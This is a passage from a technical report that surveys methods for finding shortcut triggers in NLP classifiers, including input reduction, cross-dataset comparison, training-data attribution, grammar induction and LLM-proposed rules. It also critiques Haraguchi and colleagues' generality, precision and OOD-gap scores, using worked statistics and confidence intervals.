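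Heavily masked text is also unlike anything people write. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction to expose this problem. The method deletes words instead of masking them and recalculates each word's importance after every deletion. It tries several deletion orders to find the shortest remaining text. The experiments used neural networks that predate BERT.

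When Feng and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about a passage, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model still answered correctly, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", which the model still labelled a contradiction of a premise about a man and woman dancing in the street. Reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.5 words, and reduced questions averaged 2.3. Crowd workers correctly labelled 76% of a sample of entailed SNLI pairs when they saw the full hypothesis, but 28% with the reduced one. When shown a reduced input next to one with words deleted at random, workers had no consistent preference.

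Deleting words from a question can reveal a flaw in the model even if the words left at the end are meaningless. One passage described where two football teams, the Broncos and the Panthers, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asked about the Broncos. The program deleted "Broncos" first, and the answer stayed the same, so the model evidently did not need the one word that told the teams apart. The later deletions are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues argue that models stay confident on fragments because nothing in their training taught them to be unsure about such inputs. The model could give the same answer when the question is reduced to "did" without having relied on "did" to answer the full question.

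Two of their other results help separate these possibilities. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a second model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The remainders therefore reflect more than one network's quirks, and may include cues that both models learned from SNLI. They also trained models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at 85.7%, but the average remainder grew to 2.2 words. On the reading task it grew to 5.0, and the question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" Two models with the same test accuracy can produce different triggers because they handle fragments differently. An extracted trigger is a guess about the model that the analyst still has to test on complete sentences.

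Haraguchi and colleagues may have reduced this problem by masking words instead of deleting them. Masking keeps the remaining words in their original positions, and models such as RoBERTa are pretrained on masked text. But the last steps of input reduction mask nearly all the words in a text, whereas pretraining masks only a minority.

The order of masking is also a weak point because it depends on the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change from the baseline to their real values, gives each input half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also prove that Integrated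 Gradients is the only method of its type that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this proof and similar ones fix the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance, so they don't rule out other reasonable choices.

Even with a single method, the ranking of words by importance can change during the reduction. In one question that Feng and colleagues reduced, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program deleted one unimportant word. It therefore matters whether the program recalculates the scores at each step. Haraguchi and colleagues describe sorting the tokens once, but their published pseudocode scores them again at every step. Anyone repeating their work has to choose between the two versions, which could produce different triggers. Running the extraction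 with more than one attribution method would show which triggers depend on the method, and the tests on planted shortcuts described later give some idea of which methods to trust.

This form of input reduction needs a model with a mask token. Many language models that generate text have none, and deleting words instead of masking them brings back the ungrammatical fragments that Feng and colleagues studied.

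### Comparing importance across datasets

Wang and colleagues also start from a trained model, but they rank words across a whole dataset instead of reducing one input at a time. They measure a word's importance with attention scores, which control how much a BERT-type model draws on each token when it computes its representation of another. BERT's classifier works from a special token at the start of the input, so Wang and colleagues take the final-layer attention scores from that token to each word. They weight these scores by the probability of the predicted label and average them over the dataset.

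Some very rare words get high averages by chance. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of a word's normalised score and subtract λ/log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word appears and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only 56% of the top 50 words stayed the same when they raised λ from 4 to 10, although they describe the method as not very sensitive to λ. The setting therefore matters to anyone who inspects only the top of the list.

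The ranking includes both sound evidence and shortcuts. To separate them, Wang and colleagues apply the same model to a second dataset for the same task and look for words that are important in the first dataset but not in the second. For example, "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews, unlike "good", which should matter in reviews of any kind. They compare SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with Yelp reviews, and they compare Amazon reviews of kitchen products with Amazon reviews of electronics.

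This comparison also leaves some valid evidence on the list, such as "delicious", which is useful in restaurant reviews but rare in film reviews. A third step replaces each remaining word with synonyms from dictionaries and other language resources and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. If accuracy changes very little, the program drops the word from the list. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

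To evaluate each step, Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers the top words with sample sentences. For each word, three workers judged whether it "determine[s] the sentiment in the sentence". The table gives the share of the top 50 words that the workers judged to be shortcuts.

| After this step | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ranking | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Comparison with a second dataset | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
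| Synonym replacement | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

For SST-2, the share rose from 1 word in 50 to 16 in 50. Most of that gain came from synonym replacement, because comparing film reviews with restaurant reviews left nearly all the film critics' vocabulary on the list. Even after all three steps, the workers considered about two-thirds of the words on the SST-2 list and nearly half of those on the Yelp list real evidence. The perfect score for Amazon Kitchen is less impressive than it looks, because the ranking there was already full of product words such as "utensils", "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart", which don't express sentiment. The workers' answers were fairly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). When Wang and colleagues repeated the step with Integrated Gradients instead of attention, the final shares were nearly the same, at 0.34 for SST-2 and 0.60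 for Yelp.

These figures measure how well the lists match human judgement, but not how many shortcuts the method missed or how strongly the model relied on the words it found. A second experiment gives some evidence about missed shortcuts. Wang and colleagues used a set of biographies from which other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that a model could tell the two occupations apart by gendered words. Those researchers had also listed the words that a sound model should ignore. Of the 12 that appeared in the data, the method placed 6 in its top 10 and 9 in its top 50.

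Synonym replacement has its own problems. One replacement produced "It would keep loaf I made fresh", which is not good English, so the odd wording may have changed the prediction. Another changed "iPhone" to "ipod", which is a different product. The synonym can also be a shortcut itself. If a model has learned to treat both "patio" and "terrace" as signs of a good restaurant, swapping one for the other will leave its predictions unchanged, and the program will flag neither word.

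The comparison between datasets works only if a shortcut loses its importance in at least one of them. *UNMASK* objects that this rarely happens when the datasets were collected in the same way. For example, "never" is likely to be important in both SNLI and MNLI, because crowd workers wrote the contradictions in both. Haraguchi and colleagues object that the comparison removes words such as "good" by design, even though a model can misuse them. Input reduction keeps these words as candidates, but it produces a longer list that mixes obvious evidence with real problems.

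### Tracing predictions back to training examples

Knowing which input word affected a prediction may not be enough to tell what the model learned about that word. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, therefore also search the training data. Their method, training-feature attribution, finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and highlights the tokens that made those examples influential. In their illustration, a model labels the harmless message "yo! that's sick" as toxic, and the influential training examples include "shut up!" with the exclamation mark highlighted. This suggests that the model associates exclamation marks with toxicity.

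For single tokens, the program counts which ones keep appearing at the top of influential examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". They first checked that their BERT model used the ratings. Removing the rating changed 9% of predictions, and replacing it with the most extreme opposite rating changed 38%. They then measured how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five tokens that each method ranked highest for a review. This happened in 78% of reviews with Integrated Gradients on the review alone, and in 64% with plain gradients. The combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on how they measured influence and highlighted tokens. An analyst looking for an unknown shortcut could not tell in advance which combination would work best.

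Methods that count words and labels did much worse. PMI ranked one number in its top five, and the z-test of Gardner and colleagues ranked none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair, because every review in the test set contained a rating and only the attribution methods used those reviews. The main weakness of the attribution methods is that they work best when the analyst already has inputs that contain the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe building such a set as the biggest challenge.

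Their approach can also help find abstract patterns, which input reduction can't. They gave a model trained on MNLI some HANS pairs, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Highlighting words in such a pair doesn't reveal the overlap rule, because the rule involves all of them. The influential training examples help more, because a person can see that their premises and hypotheses share many words. The approach also turned up a previously unreported pattern in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the model relied on the form of a question such as "is the gut the same as the stomach?"

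A person still has to recognise the pattern in these highlighted examples, so the method still relies partly on guesswork. Calculating each training example's influence exactly takes too much computation for large models, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues use quicker approximations, such as the similarity between the model's internal representations of two texts. Finally, they recommend altering the inputs to check each suspected pattern, much as they did with the film ratings.

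### Finding phrases and sentence relations with a grammar

*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) searches the data without using the classifier. The method learns a probabilistic grammar from the training texts, without their labels. The grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of phrases and words, with a probability for each rule. The method then finds the most likely parse of each text, a tree that shows how the rules produced it. Each complete branch of a tree is a candidate pattern, from a single word up to a long phrase.

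Friedman and colleagues rank these patterns by mutual information with the labels. Let Z be 1 if a text contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the label. Then

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z)p(y))],

where the sum runs over both values of Z and all the labels. The result is zero if the pattern gives no information about the label. Unlike PMI, which can rank very rare words highly, mutual information takes account of how often the pattern occurs.

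The grammar also groups phrases that play a similar role. In IMDb film reviews, one group contained ratings in several forms, including "3 out of 10", "my grade: d" and "1/2 from ****". A search only for numbers out of ten would have missed the letter grades. Another group contained running times and other durations, such as "30 minutes" and "2 hours". These phrases appeared in 1,412 reviews, 77% of them negative, presumably because bored viewers mention how long the film lasted.

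For pairs of sentences, Friedman and colleagues use a synchronous grammar, which builds both sentences from a single tree and so lines up their words. In SNLI, when the hypothesis replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", the pair was a contradiction 91% of the time. When the hypothesis added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", the pair was neutral 72% of the time. Input reduction could at best show that "woman" in the hypothesis leads to contradiction, while the grammar also records which word in the premise "woman" replaced.

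Many of these patterns are partly legitimate evidence. If the premise describes a man sitting and the hypothesis describes him standing, contradiction is usually the right answer. The ranking uses only the data, so it cannot show whether a classifier relies on a pattern, or whether it does so where it shouldn't. Friedman and colleagues trained BERT separately to investigate that. They criticise attribution methods because highlighting words in one input gives a hint about one prediction but doesn't measure how strongly a pattern and a label are associated across the dataset.

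The method is practical only for short pairs because its computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Doubling both lengths multiplies the time by 64. Friedman and colleagues had to leave out pairs whose lengths multiply to 225 or more, such as two 15-word sentences. This excluded about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP, a dataset of paired questions. Longer premises, like many in MNLI, would take even more time.

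### Asking a language model for rules

In *UNMASK*, a large language model reads small batches of unlabelled texts and writes short pieces of code, which are the candidate triggers. Each is a rule that is either true or false of any text. Because its candidates are code, *UNMASK* can look for relations between longer sentences. For example, one rule for NLI is true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.

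Language models often propose the same rule several times or write code that doesn't match the rule's description. *UNMASK* removes duplicates, runs the code on the texts that prompted it, and has a second language model judge whether the output fits the description. If it doesn't, the first model rewrites the code. A later step merges rules that have similar wording and are true of mostly the same texts. The process began with 625 candidates from 5,000 MNLI pairs. Removing duplicates left 395, the code checks reduced these to 301, and merging left 172.

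The next stage tests whether each rule is associated with a label. For each rule and label, the program counts the texts in four groups, according to whether the rule is true and whether the text has the label. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability that an association at least this strong would arise by chance. The test doesn't use a normal approximation, so it also works for rules that are true of only a few texts. The odds ratio measures the strength of the association. For example, the rule for negation in the hypothesis is true of about 32% of contradictions and 14% of other pairs. The odds are about 0.47 (0.32/0.68) and 0.16 (0.14/0.86), and their ratio is close to the reported value of 2.86.

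With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests, so some rules will look significant by chance. *UNMASK* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The program sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. With α = 0.05 and m = 516, the threshold is about 0.0001 for the lowest p-value and about 0.01 for the hundredth. The stricter Bonferroni correction would use 0.0001 for every test.

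An association that passes this test must also be significant, with a large enough odds ratio, in a separate part of the data. The program then discards rules that are true of almost every text with a label, or that predict the label poorly. It scores the rest by odds ratio, coverage and precision, keeps one from each group of rules that tend to occur together, and returns the top ten.

For MNLI, three of the ten rules link word overlap with entailment, six link negations or words such as "always" with contradiction, and the last links long hypotheses with neutral. Most of these patterns are well known, which shows that the process can recover known shortcuts. But researchers had published the overlap and negation patterns years before, so the language model may have reproduced them from its training data instead of inferring them from the texts. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this. Results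 on a new or private dataset would be better evidence that the method can discover shortcuts.

On CivilComments, a large set of online comments that people labelled for toxicity, the ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults. Without access to the group labels, *UNMASK* found rules that mention six of the eight groups the dataset tracks, including Christians, Muslims and black people. It missed the rules for men and women.

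A rule's description can still be misleading after the checks. The rule described as "contradictory absolute terms" across the two sentences is true whenever exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the sentences don't contradict each other. The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, looks for words such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. It covers only 1% of contradictions, so the estimate is based on very few pairs. It therefore helps to read the code and check the counts when using the output.

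The statistical filter can't separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence either. When *UNMASK* examined IMDb reviews, all ten rules it kept were lists of opinion words such as "bad" and "excellent". A later stage edits the texts to test whether a classifier misuses a pattern. *UNMASK* also can't find cues that don't fit in a line of code, such as topic or writing style.

### Choosing a source of candidates

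An analyst who wants to know which words an existing classifier responds to can start with input reduction. It doesn't need labels or a second dataset at this stage, and it can return combinations of words. For patterns that involve two sentences, it is better to start with a grammar or a set of rules, though the analyst then needs to test the results against the model. Combining methods helps because they miss different triggers. For instance, input reduction might find "soon" but miss word overlap, while a language model might propose word overlap immediately but never propose "soon".

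| Method | What it can find | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reduction (Haraguchi and colleagues) | Words and combinations of words that hold a prediction in place | A classifier with a mask token, and texts like its training data | The importance scores put the right words last, and the model treats masked text much as it treats real text |
| Cross-dataset comparison (Wang and colleagues) | Single words that matter in one dataset but not another | A classifier, two datasets for the task, and a source of synonyms | Shortcuts lose importance in the second dataset, and a sound model treats synonyms alike |
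| Training-feature attribution (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | Single tokens, and abstract patterns that a person can recognise in highlighted examples | A classifier, its training data, and inputs that contain the shortcut | The influence and importance scores are reliable |
| Grammar induction (Friedman and colleagues) | Phrases, and replacements or additions between two short sentences | Labelled data and considerable computing time, but no classifier | The pattern forms a branch of a parse tree, and its link with the label is worth investigating |
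| Proposed rules with statistical filtering (*UNMASK*) | Any pattern that fits in a line of code, including overlap and length | Labelled data and large language models, but no classifier at this stage | The language model thinks of the pattern, and the code matches its description |

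## Score each shortcut's influence

Running input reduction on 1,000 inputs can produce up to 1,000 inference patterns, many of which will describe sensible behaviour. To sort the patterns, Haraguchi and colleagues calculate each one's generality (g), IID precision (iid_acc) and OOD gap (Δ).

### What the three measures calculate

Suppose a pattern has trigger w and label l. Let f(x) be the model's label for input x, and let y be the correct label. E_OOD(w) is the set of OOD inputs that contain the trigger, and E_IID(w) is the matching set of IID inputs. 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

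Generality is the percentage of matching OOD inputs that receive the pattern's label:

g = 100 × Σ 1[f(x) = l] / |E_OOD(w)|,

where the sum runs over E_OOD(w). Each pattern comes from a single input, so the model's response to the trigger might be a one-off. A high g means that the model usually gives the same label when the trigger appears in new text. Haraguchi and colleagues treat g as a proxy for severity, but it takes no account of the correct labels. It can be high because the model keeps making the same mistake or because the label is usually right.

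IID precision shows how well the pattern works on familiar data:

iid_acc = 100 × Σ 1[f(x) = l and y = l] / Σ 1[f(x) = l],

with both sums over E_IID(w). The name suggests accuracy, but the formula is a precision, because it leaves out matching inputs to which the model gave some other label. If 1,000 IID inputs contain the trigger and the model gives l to only five of them, all correctly, iid_acc is 100 even though the model hardly ever follows the pattern.

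The OOD gap compares the model's F1 score on the matching OOD inputs with its F1 score on the whole OOD dataset, D_OOD:

Δ = F1(E_OOD(w)) − F1(D_OOD).

A negative Δ means the model does worse on the matching inputs than on the OOD data in general. This comparison is needed because most models do worse on all kinds of unfamiliar text, so a low score on the matching inputs alone would not show that the trigger is a problem. The calculation includes all matching inputs, whatever label they received, so two patterns with the same trigger but different labels have the same Δ.

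### The decision rule

Haraguchi and colleagues classify a pattern as shortcut reasoning if g is above 50, iid_acc is above 70 and Δ is below −0.05. They drop patterns with fewer than 100 matching OOD inputs, because g would be unreliable for them.

The threshold for Δ is −0.05, a fraction, but the results table gives Δ in points, so the threshold there is −5. Applying −0.05 to the table's figures would accept a drop of a tenth of a point.

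An earlier paper in Japanese, *一般性を考慮した言語処理モデルの Shortcut Reasoningの自動検出* (Haraguchi, Shirai and Inoue, 2023), writes the threshold as −5. It has no iid_acc and instead counts a pattern as meeting the IID condition if its label is correct for the one input it came from, which is much weaker evidence than precision over many inputs.

### An invented example

Suppose a sentiment model trained on tweets has the pattern "waiting" → negative, perhaps because people often tweet about late trains. In this made-up example, the model labels 400 tweets containing "waiting" as negative, and 380 of them really are negative, so iid_acc is 380/400, or 95%.

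The OOD data is 10,000 product reviews, of which 200 contain "waiting". The model labels 150 of the 200 negative, so g is 75. It classifies 120 of the 200 correctly, so its accuracy is 60% on these reviews, compared with 72% on all the reviews. If we use accuracy in place of F1, Δ is −12 points, or −0.12. The pattern meets every condition, so it counts as shortcut reasoning.

The model made 80 errors on the reviews with "waiting", but Δ doesn't show how many of them were incorrect negative labels. If the model was wrong on all 50 reviews it didn't label negative, only 30 of its negative labels were errors, and its precision for the pattern was 80%. If it was right on those 50, all 80 errors were negative labels, and its precision was 47%. The pattern is much more harmful in the second case, but g, iid_acc and Δ are the same in both.

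### What the experiment found

Haraguchi and colleagues tested two publicly available RoBERTa models, one for NLI and one for sentiment. The NLI model was fine-tuned on MNLI, and they scored its patterns on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model. The sentiment model was fine-tuned on tweets from TweetEval, and they scored its patterns on 200,000 English Amazon reviews, counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. Both OOD sets were training splits, but neither model had trained on them. The overall F1 was 77.8 on ANLI and 60.3 on the Amazon reviews.

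For each task, they extracted patterns from both the training split and a test or validation split. Their paper reports these examples:

| Pattern | Matching inputs | g | Δ (points) | iid_acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the hypothesis → contradiction | 1,515 | 80.3 | −9.0 | 99.3 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis → neutral | 142 | 64.1 | −6.5 | 100.0 |
| "is" and "always" in the hypothesis → neutral | 102 | 60.8 | −5.2 | 96.6 |
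| "not" in the hypothesis → contradiction | 8,708 | 55.0 | −55.6 (doubtful) | 94.5 |
| "worst" → negative | 158 | 97.5 | −25.4 | 81.7 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 184 | 96.2 | −7.2 | 100.0 |
| "Perfect" → positive | 324 | 96.0 | −12.9 | 88.6 |
| "poor" → negative | 458 | 87.1 | −12.9 | 76.0 |

The original table labels the counts of matching inputs as IID matches, but they are almost certainly OOD matches. The Japanese paper gives the same counts for several of these patterns and defines the counts on the OOD data. Haraguchi's master's thesis, *言語モデルの推論能力に関する研究* (原口, 2024), lists the patterns from each split separately, and the counts for "never" and "not" are the same in both lists, although MNLI's training split is about 40 times the size of the other split.

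The thesis lists 16 different NLI patterns, 5 of which came from both splits, and 36 sentiment patterns, 13 of which came from both. A sample of 1,000 inputs therefore finds only some of the patterns that meet the rule. Several of the less prominent patterns deserve as much attention as those in the paper. For example, "been" in the hypothesis leads to the neutral label with a g of 77.6 and a Δ of −9.7. It has 2,496 matches, about 18 times as many as "soon".

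The patterns the researchers presented as new also changed. The Japanese paper reported "popular" → neutral, with a g of 85.3 and a Δ of −9.4, and "as", "well" → neutral, with a g of 60.9 and a Δ of −12.0. The thesis's tables include neither of these, but they do include "soon" and the pair "is" and "always". Different random samples or the new condition on iid_acc could explain the change.

原口 found no new shortcuts in the sentiment experiment, and no triggers as irrelevant as "Spielberg". 原口 suggests that swapping the IID and OOD datasets might give a different result. The closest case is "always" → positive, which only just meets the rule (g = 51.6, iid_acc = 76.2, Δ = −5.3).

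### Problems with the reported F1 scores

The gap for "not" is too large to accept without checking. Subtracting 55.6 from the overall F1 of 77.8 leaves 22.2, less than random guessing would score with three equally common labels. The thesis gives a gap of −51.6 for the same pattern, and 原口 and colleagues give −22.8. All three versions have the same 8,708 matches and almost the same g.

The thesis value also conflicts with others in the same table. It implies an F1 of 26.2 for hypotheses containing "not". If F1 were accuracy, the model would have labelled about 2,280 of these 8,708 pairs correctly. But that would include about 1,460 of the 2,381 pairs that also contain "is" (F1 61.4) and about 900 of the 1,329 that also contain "did" (F1 67.4). These two groups alone would exceed the total unless many hypotheses contain both "is" and "did". F1 is not the same as accuracy, so this doesn't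 prove an error, but the gap for "not" should be measured again before anyone relies on it.

Other gaps changed less between versions, but still enough to matter with a threshold of 5 points. Δ went from −11.9 to −7.2 for "Excellent" and from −7.7 to −9.0 for "never", again with the same number of matches.

Neither the paper nor the thesis states how the researchers averaged F1 over the three labels. The result for "worst" suggests that they used macro-F1, the plain average of each label's F1, which counts a rare label as much as a common one. The reported gap implies an F1 of 34.9 on the 158 reviews containing "worst". If they had used the main alternative, micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label, the model would have been right about only 55 of these reviews. It labelled about 154 of them negative, so at least 99 reviews containing "worst" would need to have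 three stars or more, which is hard to believe.

Macro-F1 can produce a score that low even when the model is nearly always right. Suppose 150 of the 158 reviews are negative and the model labels all 158 negative. Its accuracy is 95% and its F1 for negative is 97%, but its F1 for both neutral and positive is zero because it never uses those labels. The macro-F1 is about 32%, which gives a Δ of about −28 from a base of 60.3.

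If Haraguchi and colleagues used macro-F1, this effect could explain part of why almost all the sentiment shortcuts were opinion words. Reviews with "worst" or "Excellent" mostly have one label, so a few mistakes on the rarer labels lower macro-F1 sharply. They found that the patterns with the largest gaps mostly failed on neutral reviews, so the mistakes are real, but Δ does not show how many there were. Reporting accuracy, or the number of errors for each correct label, would show this.

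The overall F1 of 77.8 on ANLI is high for a dataset that people wrote to fool models, probably because the experiment used the training split of ANLI's third round, which has 100,459 pairs. ANLI's test items are pairs that fooled a model, but the training split also includes pairs that the model answered correctly. The baseline for Δ is therefore an average over easy and difficult pairs, so a trigger that is more common in the difficult ones will have a negative Δ whether or not the model relies on it.

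### Missing base rates

In the invented example, a g of 75 sounds high, but its meaning depends on how often the model uses the label for any review. If it labels 60% of all reviews negative, those with "waiting" are only 1.25 times as likely to get that label. If it labels 30% of them negative, they are 2.5 times as likely. This ratio is called lift:

lift = g / b,

where b is the percentage of all OOD inputs that receive the label from the model. *Shortcut Learning in NLI*, a project page, uses the same ratio with the correct labels of a dataset in place of a model's predictions. In its training data, 99.5% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, a lift of 3.00.

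A fixed threshold of 50 for g is therefore strict for a rare label and lenient for a common one. If a model gives a label to 55% of all inputs, an ordinary word with no effect on the prediction will usually pass. The g of 51.6 for "always" → positive would be unremarkable if the sentiment model labels about half of all reviews positive. Lift can never exceed 100/b. A label that the model gives to 60% of inputs can't have a lift above 1.67, so it helps to report b next to the ratio.

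IID precision has a similar problem. Haraguchi and colleagues require the iid_acc threshold to be above chance accuracy, which they give as 0.33 for three labels. But chance precision is the share of matching inputs that have the label. A model that randomly assigned contradiction to hypotheses containing "nobody" would still have an iid_acc of about 99.5 on the data described above. A high iid_acc can therefore come almost entirely from a correlation in the dataset, without the model using the word.

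Held-out data gives a fairer estimate of iid_acc than training data, because a model may have memorised the answers to its training examples. In the thesis, the precision for "nice" → positive is 92.5 on the training split but 71.4 on the test split, just above the threshold. For "Great", it is 94.7 on the training split and 80.0 on the test split. A few patterns have higher precision on the test split.

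### Other causes of a negative gap

A negative Δ shows that inputs containing a trigger are difficult for the model, but something other than the trigger may be the cause. For example, a hypothesis with "never" covers every occasion, so it can be hard to check against a long premise. A model that takes both sentences fully into account might still make more mistakes on such pairs than on others.

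The mix of labels can also create a gap. Suppose a sentiment model is right about 80% of positive reviews, 80% of negative reviews and 30% of neutral ones. If 20% of all reviews are neutral, its overall accuracy is 70%. If 40% of the reviews mentioning "packaging" are neutral, its accuracy on those reviews is 60%, and Δ is −10 points. The model could get this result even if it ignored the word "packaging". Comparing accuracy separately for each correct label would reveal the cause, since the model would do equally well with and without the word.

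The rule can also miss a shortcut. Suppose the model's accuracy on inputs with a trigger falls from 95% on IID data to 75% on OOD data, while its accuracy on the whole OOD set is 72%. Δ is then +3, so the rule doesn't flag the pattern even though accuracy fell by 20 points. This happens because the model also does badly on the rest of the OOD data, which lowers the baseline.

Very common triggers are harder to detect for a different reason. The baseline includes the inputs that contain the trigger, so a common trigger lowers the score it is compared with. If a share q of the OOD inputs contain the trigger, and accuracy is a₁ on those inputs and a₀ on the rest, then

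Δ = (1 − q)(a₁ − a₀).

With q at 2%, as in the invented example, the effect is negligible, but if half the inputs contain the trigger, Δ is only half the real difference. Comparing the matching inputs with the non-matching ones avoids this problem.

### How often the trigger occurs

Beyond requiring at least 100 matches, the measures don't account for how common a trigger is. In the invented example, "waiting" occurs in 2% of the reviews, and accuracy on those reviews is 12 points below average. Raising it to the average would increase overall accuracy by 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points.

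The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much the reported patterns hurt performance. The last column of the table is each count divided by the size of the OOD dataset, multiplied by the size of the gap. F1 scores don't add up the way accuracies do, so this column is useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Trigger and label | Share of OOD inputs | Δ (points) | Approximate overall cost (points) |
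|---|---|---|---|
| "been" → neutral | 2.5% | −9.7 | 0.24 |
| "never" → contradiction | 1.5% | −9.0 | 0.14 |
| "soon" → neutral | 0.14% | −6.5 | 0.01 |
| "is", "always" → neutral | 0.10% | −5.2 | 0.005 |
| "great" → positive | 2.5% | −9.2 | 0.23 |
| "love" → positive | 1.2% | −11.6 | 0.14 |
| "worst" → negative | 0.08% | −25.4 | 0.02 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 0.09% | −7.2 | 0.01 |

"Worst" has by far the largest gap of the sentiment triggers here, but "great" lowers the overall score more than ten times as much because it is so common. A list sorted by g or Δ would put "worst" first. Fixing any one of these patterns would make little difference to the overall score.

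The errors attributed to each pattern can't be added together, because every hypothesis that matches the pattern with "did" and "not" also matches the one with "not" alone, so a sum would count the same errors twice. The lists also split some words into several entries. "Great" and "great" appear separately, with 1,627 and 5,092 matches, because RoBERTa treats them as different tokens. A word with 80 capitalised and 80 lower-case matches would fall below the minimum of 100 in both forms, despite having 160 in total. It is better to combine the forms before counting, unless the model responds to them differently.

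These shares describe the test data and may differ elsewhere. If a company's customers use "waiting" in 10% of their messages, the same 12-point gap would mean a loss of 1.2 points overall. An average is also a poor measure of harm, because a mistake in one message in a thousand may still be serious if it always affects the same group of people.

### Sampling error

With only 100 matches, chance alone can move g by several points. If p is the observed proportion and n the number of matching inputs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

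p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a g of 60 with 100 matches, this gives 60 ± 9.6, or about 50 to 70. The pair "is" and "always" has almost exactly these figures. Another pattern in the thesis links "Power" in the premise to entailment, with a g of 52.1 and 163 matches. Its interval runs from about 44 to 60, so the data doesn't show whether the pattern belongs above or below the threshold of 50. The interval would be wider if many of the 163 matches shared the same premise, because the formula assumes independent inputs.

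The uncertainty in Δ matters more for the results. The intervals below treat F1 as accuracy and ignore the small uncertainty in the overall score. For "never", with 1,515 matches, Δ is −9.0 ± 2.3 points, which is clearly negative. For "soon", with 142 matches, it is −6.5 ± 7.4, and for "is" and "always" it is −5.2 ± 8.7, so both intervals include zero. The evidence of harm to performance is therefore weakest for the two patterns that the paper presents as previously unknown shortcuts.

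For macro-F1, this approximation can give too narrow a range because the score may depend on a handful of inputs with a rare label, so a bootstrap is safer. The program draws a new sample of the same size from the OOD data, with replacement, and recalculates Δ. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Testing many patterns makes chance results more likely. Suppose a trigger has no effect and the model's accuracy is 72% with or without it. With 100 matches, the measured gap will be below −5 points roughly one time in eight, but with 1,000 matches this almost never happens. Among the patterns that pass, the measured gaps also tend to be larger than the true ones, because patterns are more likely to pass when chance pushes their estimates down. An analyst can correct for this by choosing patterns on one half of the OOD data and measuring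 them again on the other half.

The published results omit the number of IID matches, so the uncertainty in iid_acc is unknown. Many values from the tweet test set equal simple fractions, such as 80.0 (4/5), 87.5 (7/8) and 91.7 (11/12), which suggests that some come from very few tweets. If the precision of 100 for "Excellent" came from eight tweets, for example, the exact 95% interval would extend down to 63, below the threshold of 70.

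The list depends heavily on the chosen thresholds. The thesis has 15 NLI patterns, excluding "not". If the limit for Δ were −10 points instead of −5, only 5 would remain, and "never" and "soon" would disappear.

### A fuller set of scores

Reporting a few more figures for each pattern could help fill the gaps in the published method. The format below is this report's proposal, not part of Haraguchi and colleagues' work. It uses the invented example and also assumes that the model labels 30% of all reviews negative and that, of the 150 reviews with "waiting" that it labelled negative, 90 really are negative.

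| Score | Calculation | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 200 of 10,000 reviews contain the trigger | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Generality | 150 of 200 receive the label | 75% | 69% to 81% |
| Lift over base rate | 75% / 30% | 2.5 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| IID precision, on held-out data | 380 of 400 are correct | 95% | 93% to 97% |
| OOD precision | 90 of 150 are correct | 60% | 52% to 68% |
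| OOD gap in accuracy | 60% − 72% | −12 points | −19 to −5 |
| Overall cost | 2% × 12 points | 0.24 points | 0.11 to 0.37 |

OOD precision is calculated the same way as iid_acc, but on the other dataset. In this example, it lets us answer the question we couldn't answer with Δ. The model's negative labels for texts with "waiting" are right 95% of the time on tweets but only 60% on reviews. The gap is probably real, though the upper end of its interval is only just below the threshold of −5 points.

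An analyst could sort the patterns by overall harm and start with those whose intervals for Δ exclude zero. Patterns with a large gap but few matches are worth keeping on a separate list until there is more data. For any pattern near the top, the analyst should also calculate the gap separately for each correct label, to check that the mix of labels isn't causing it.

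## Choose the out-of-distribution data

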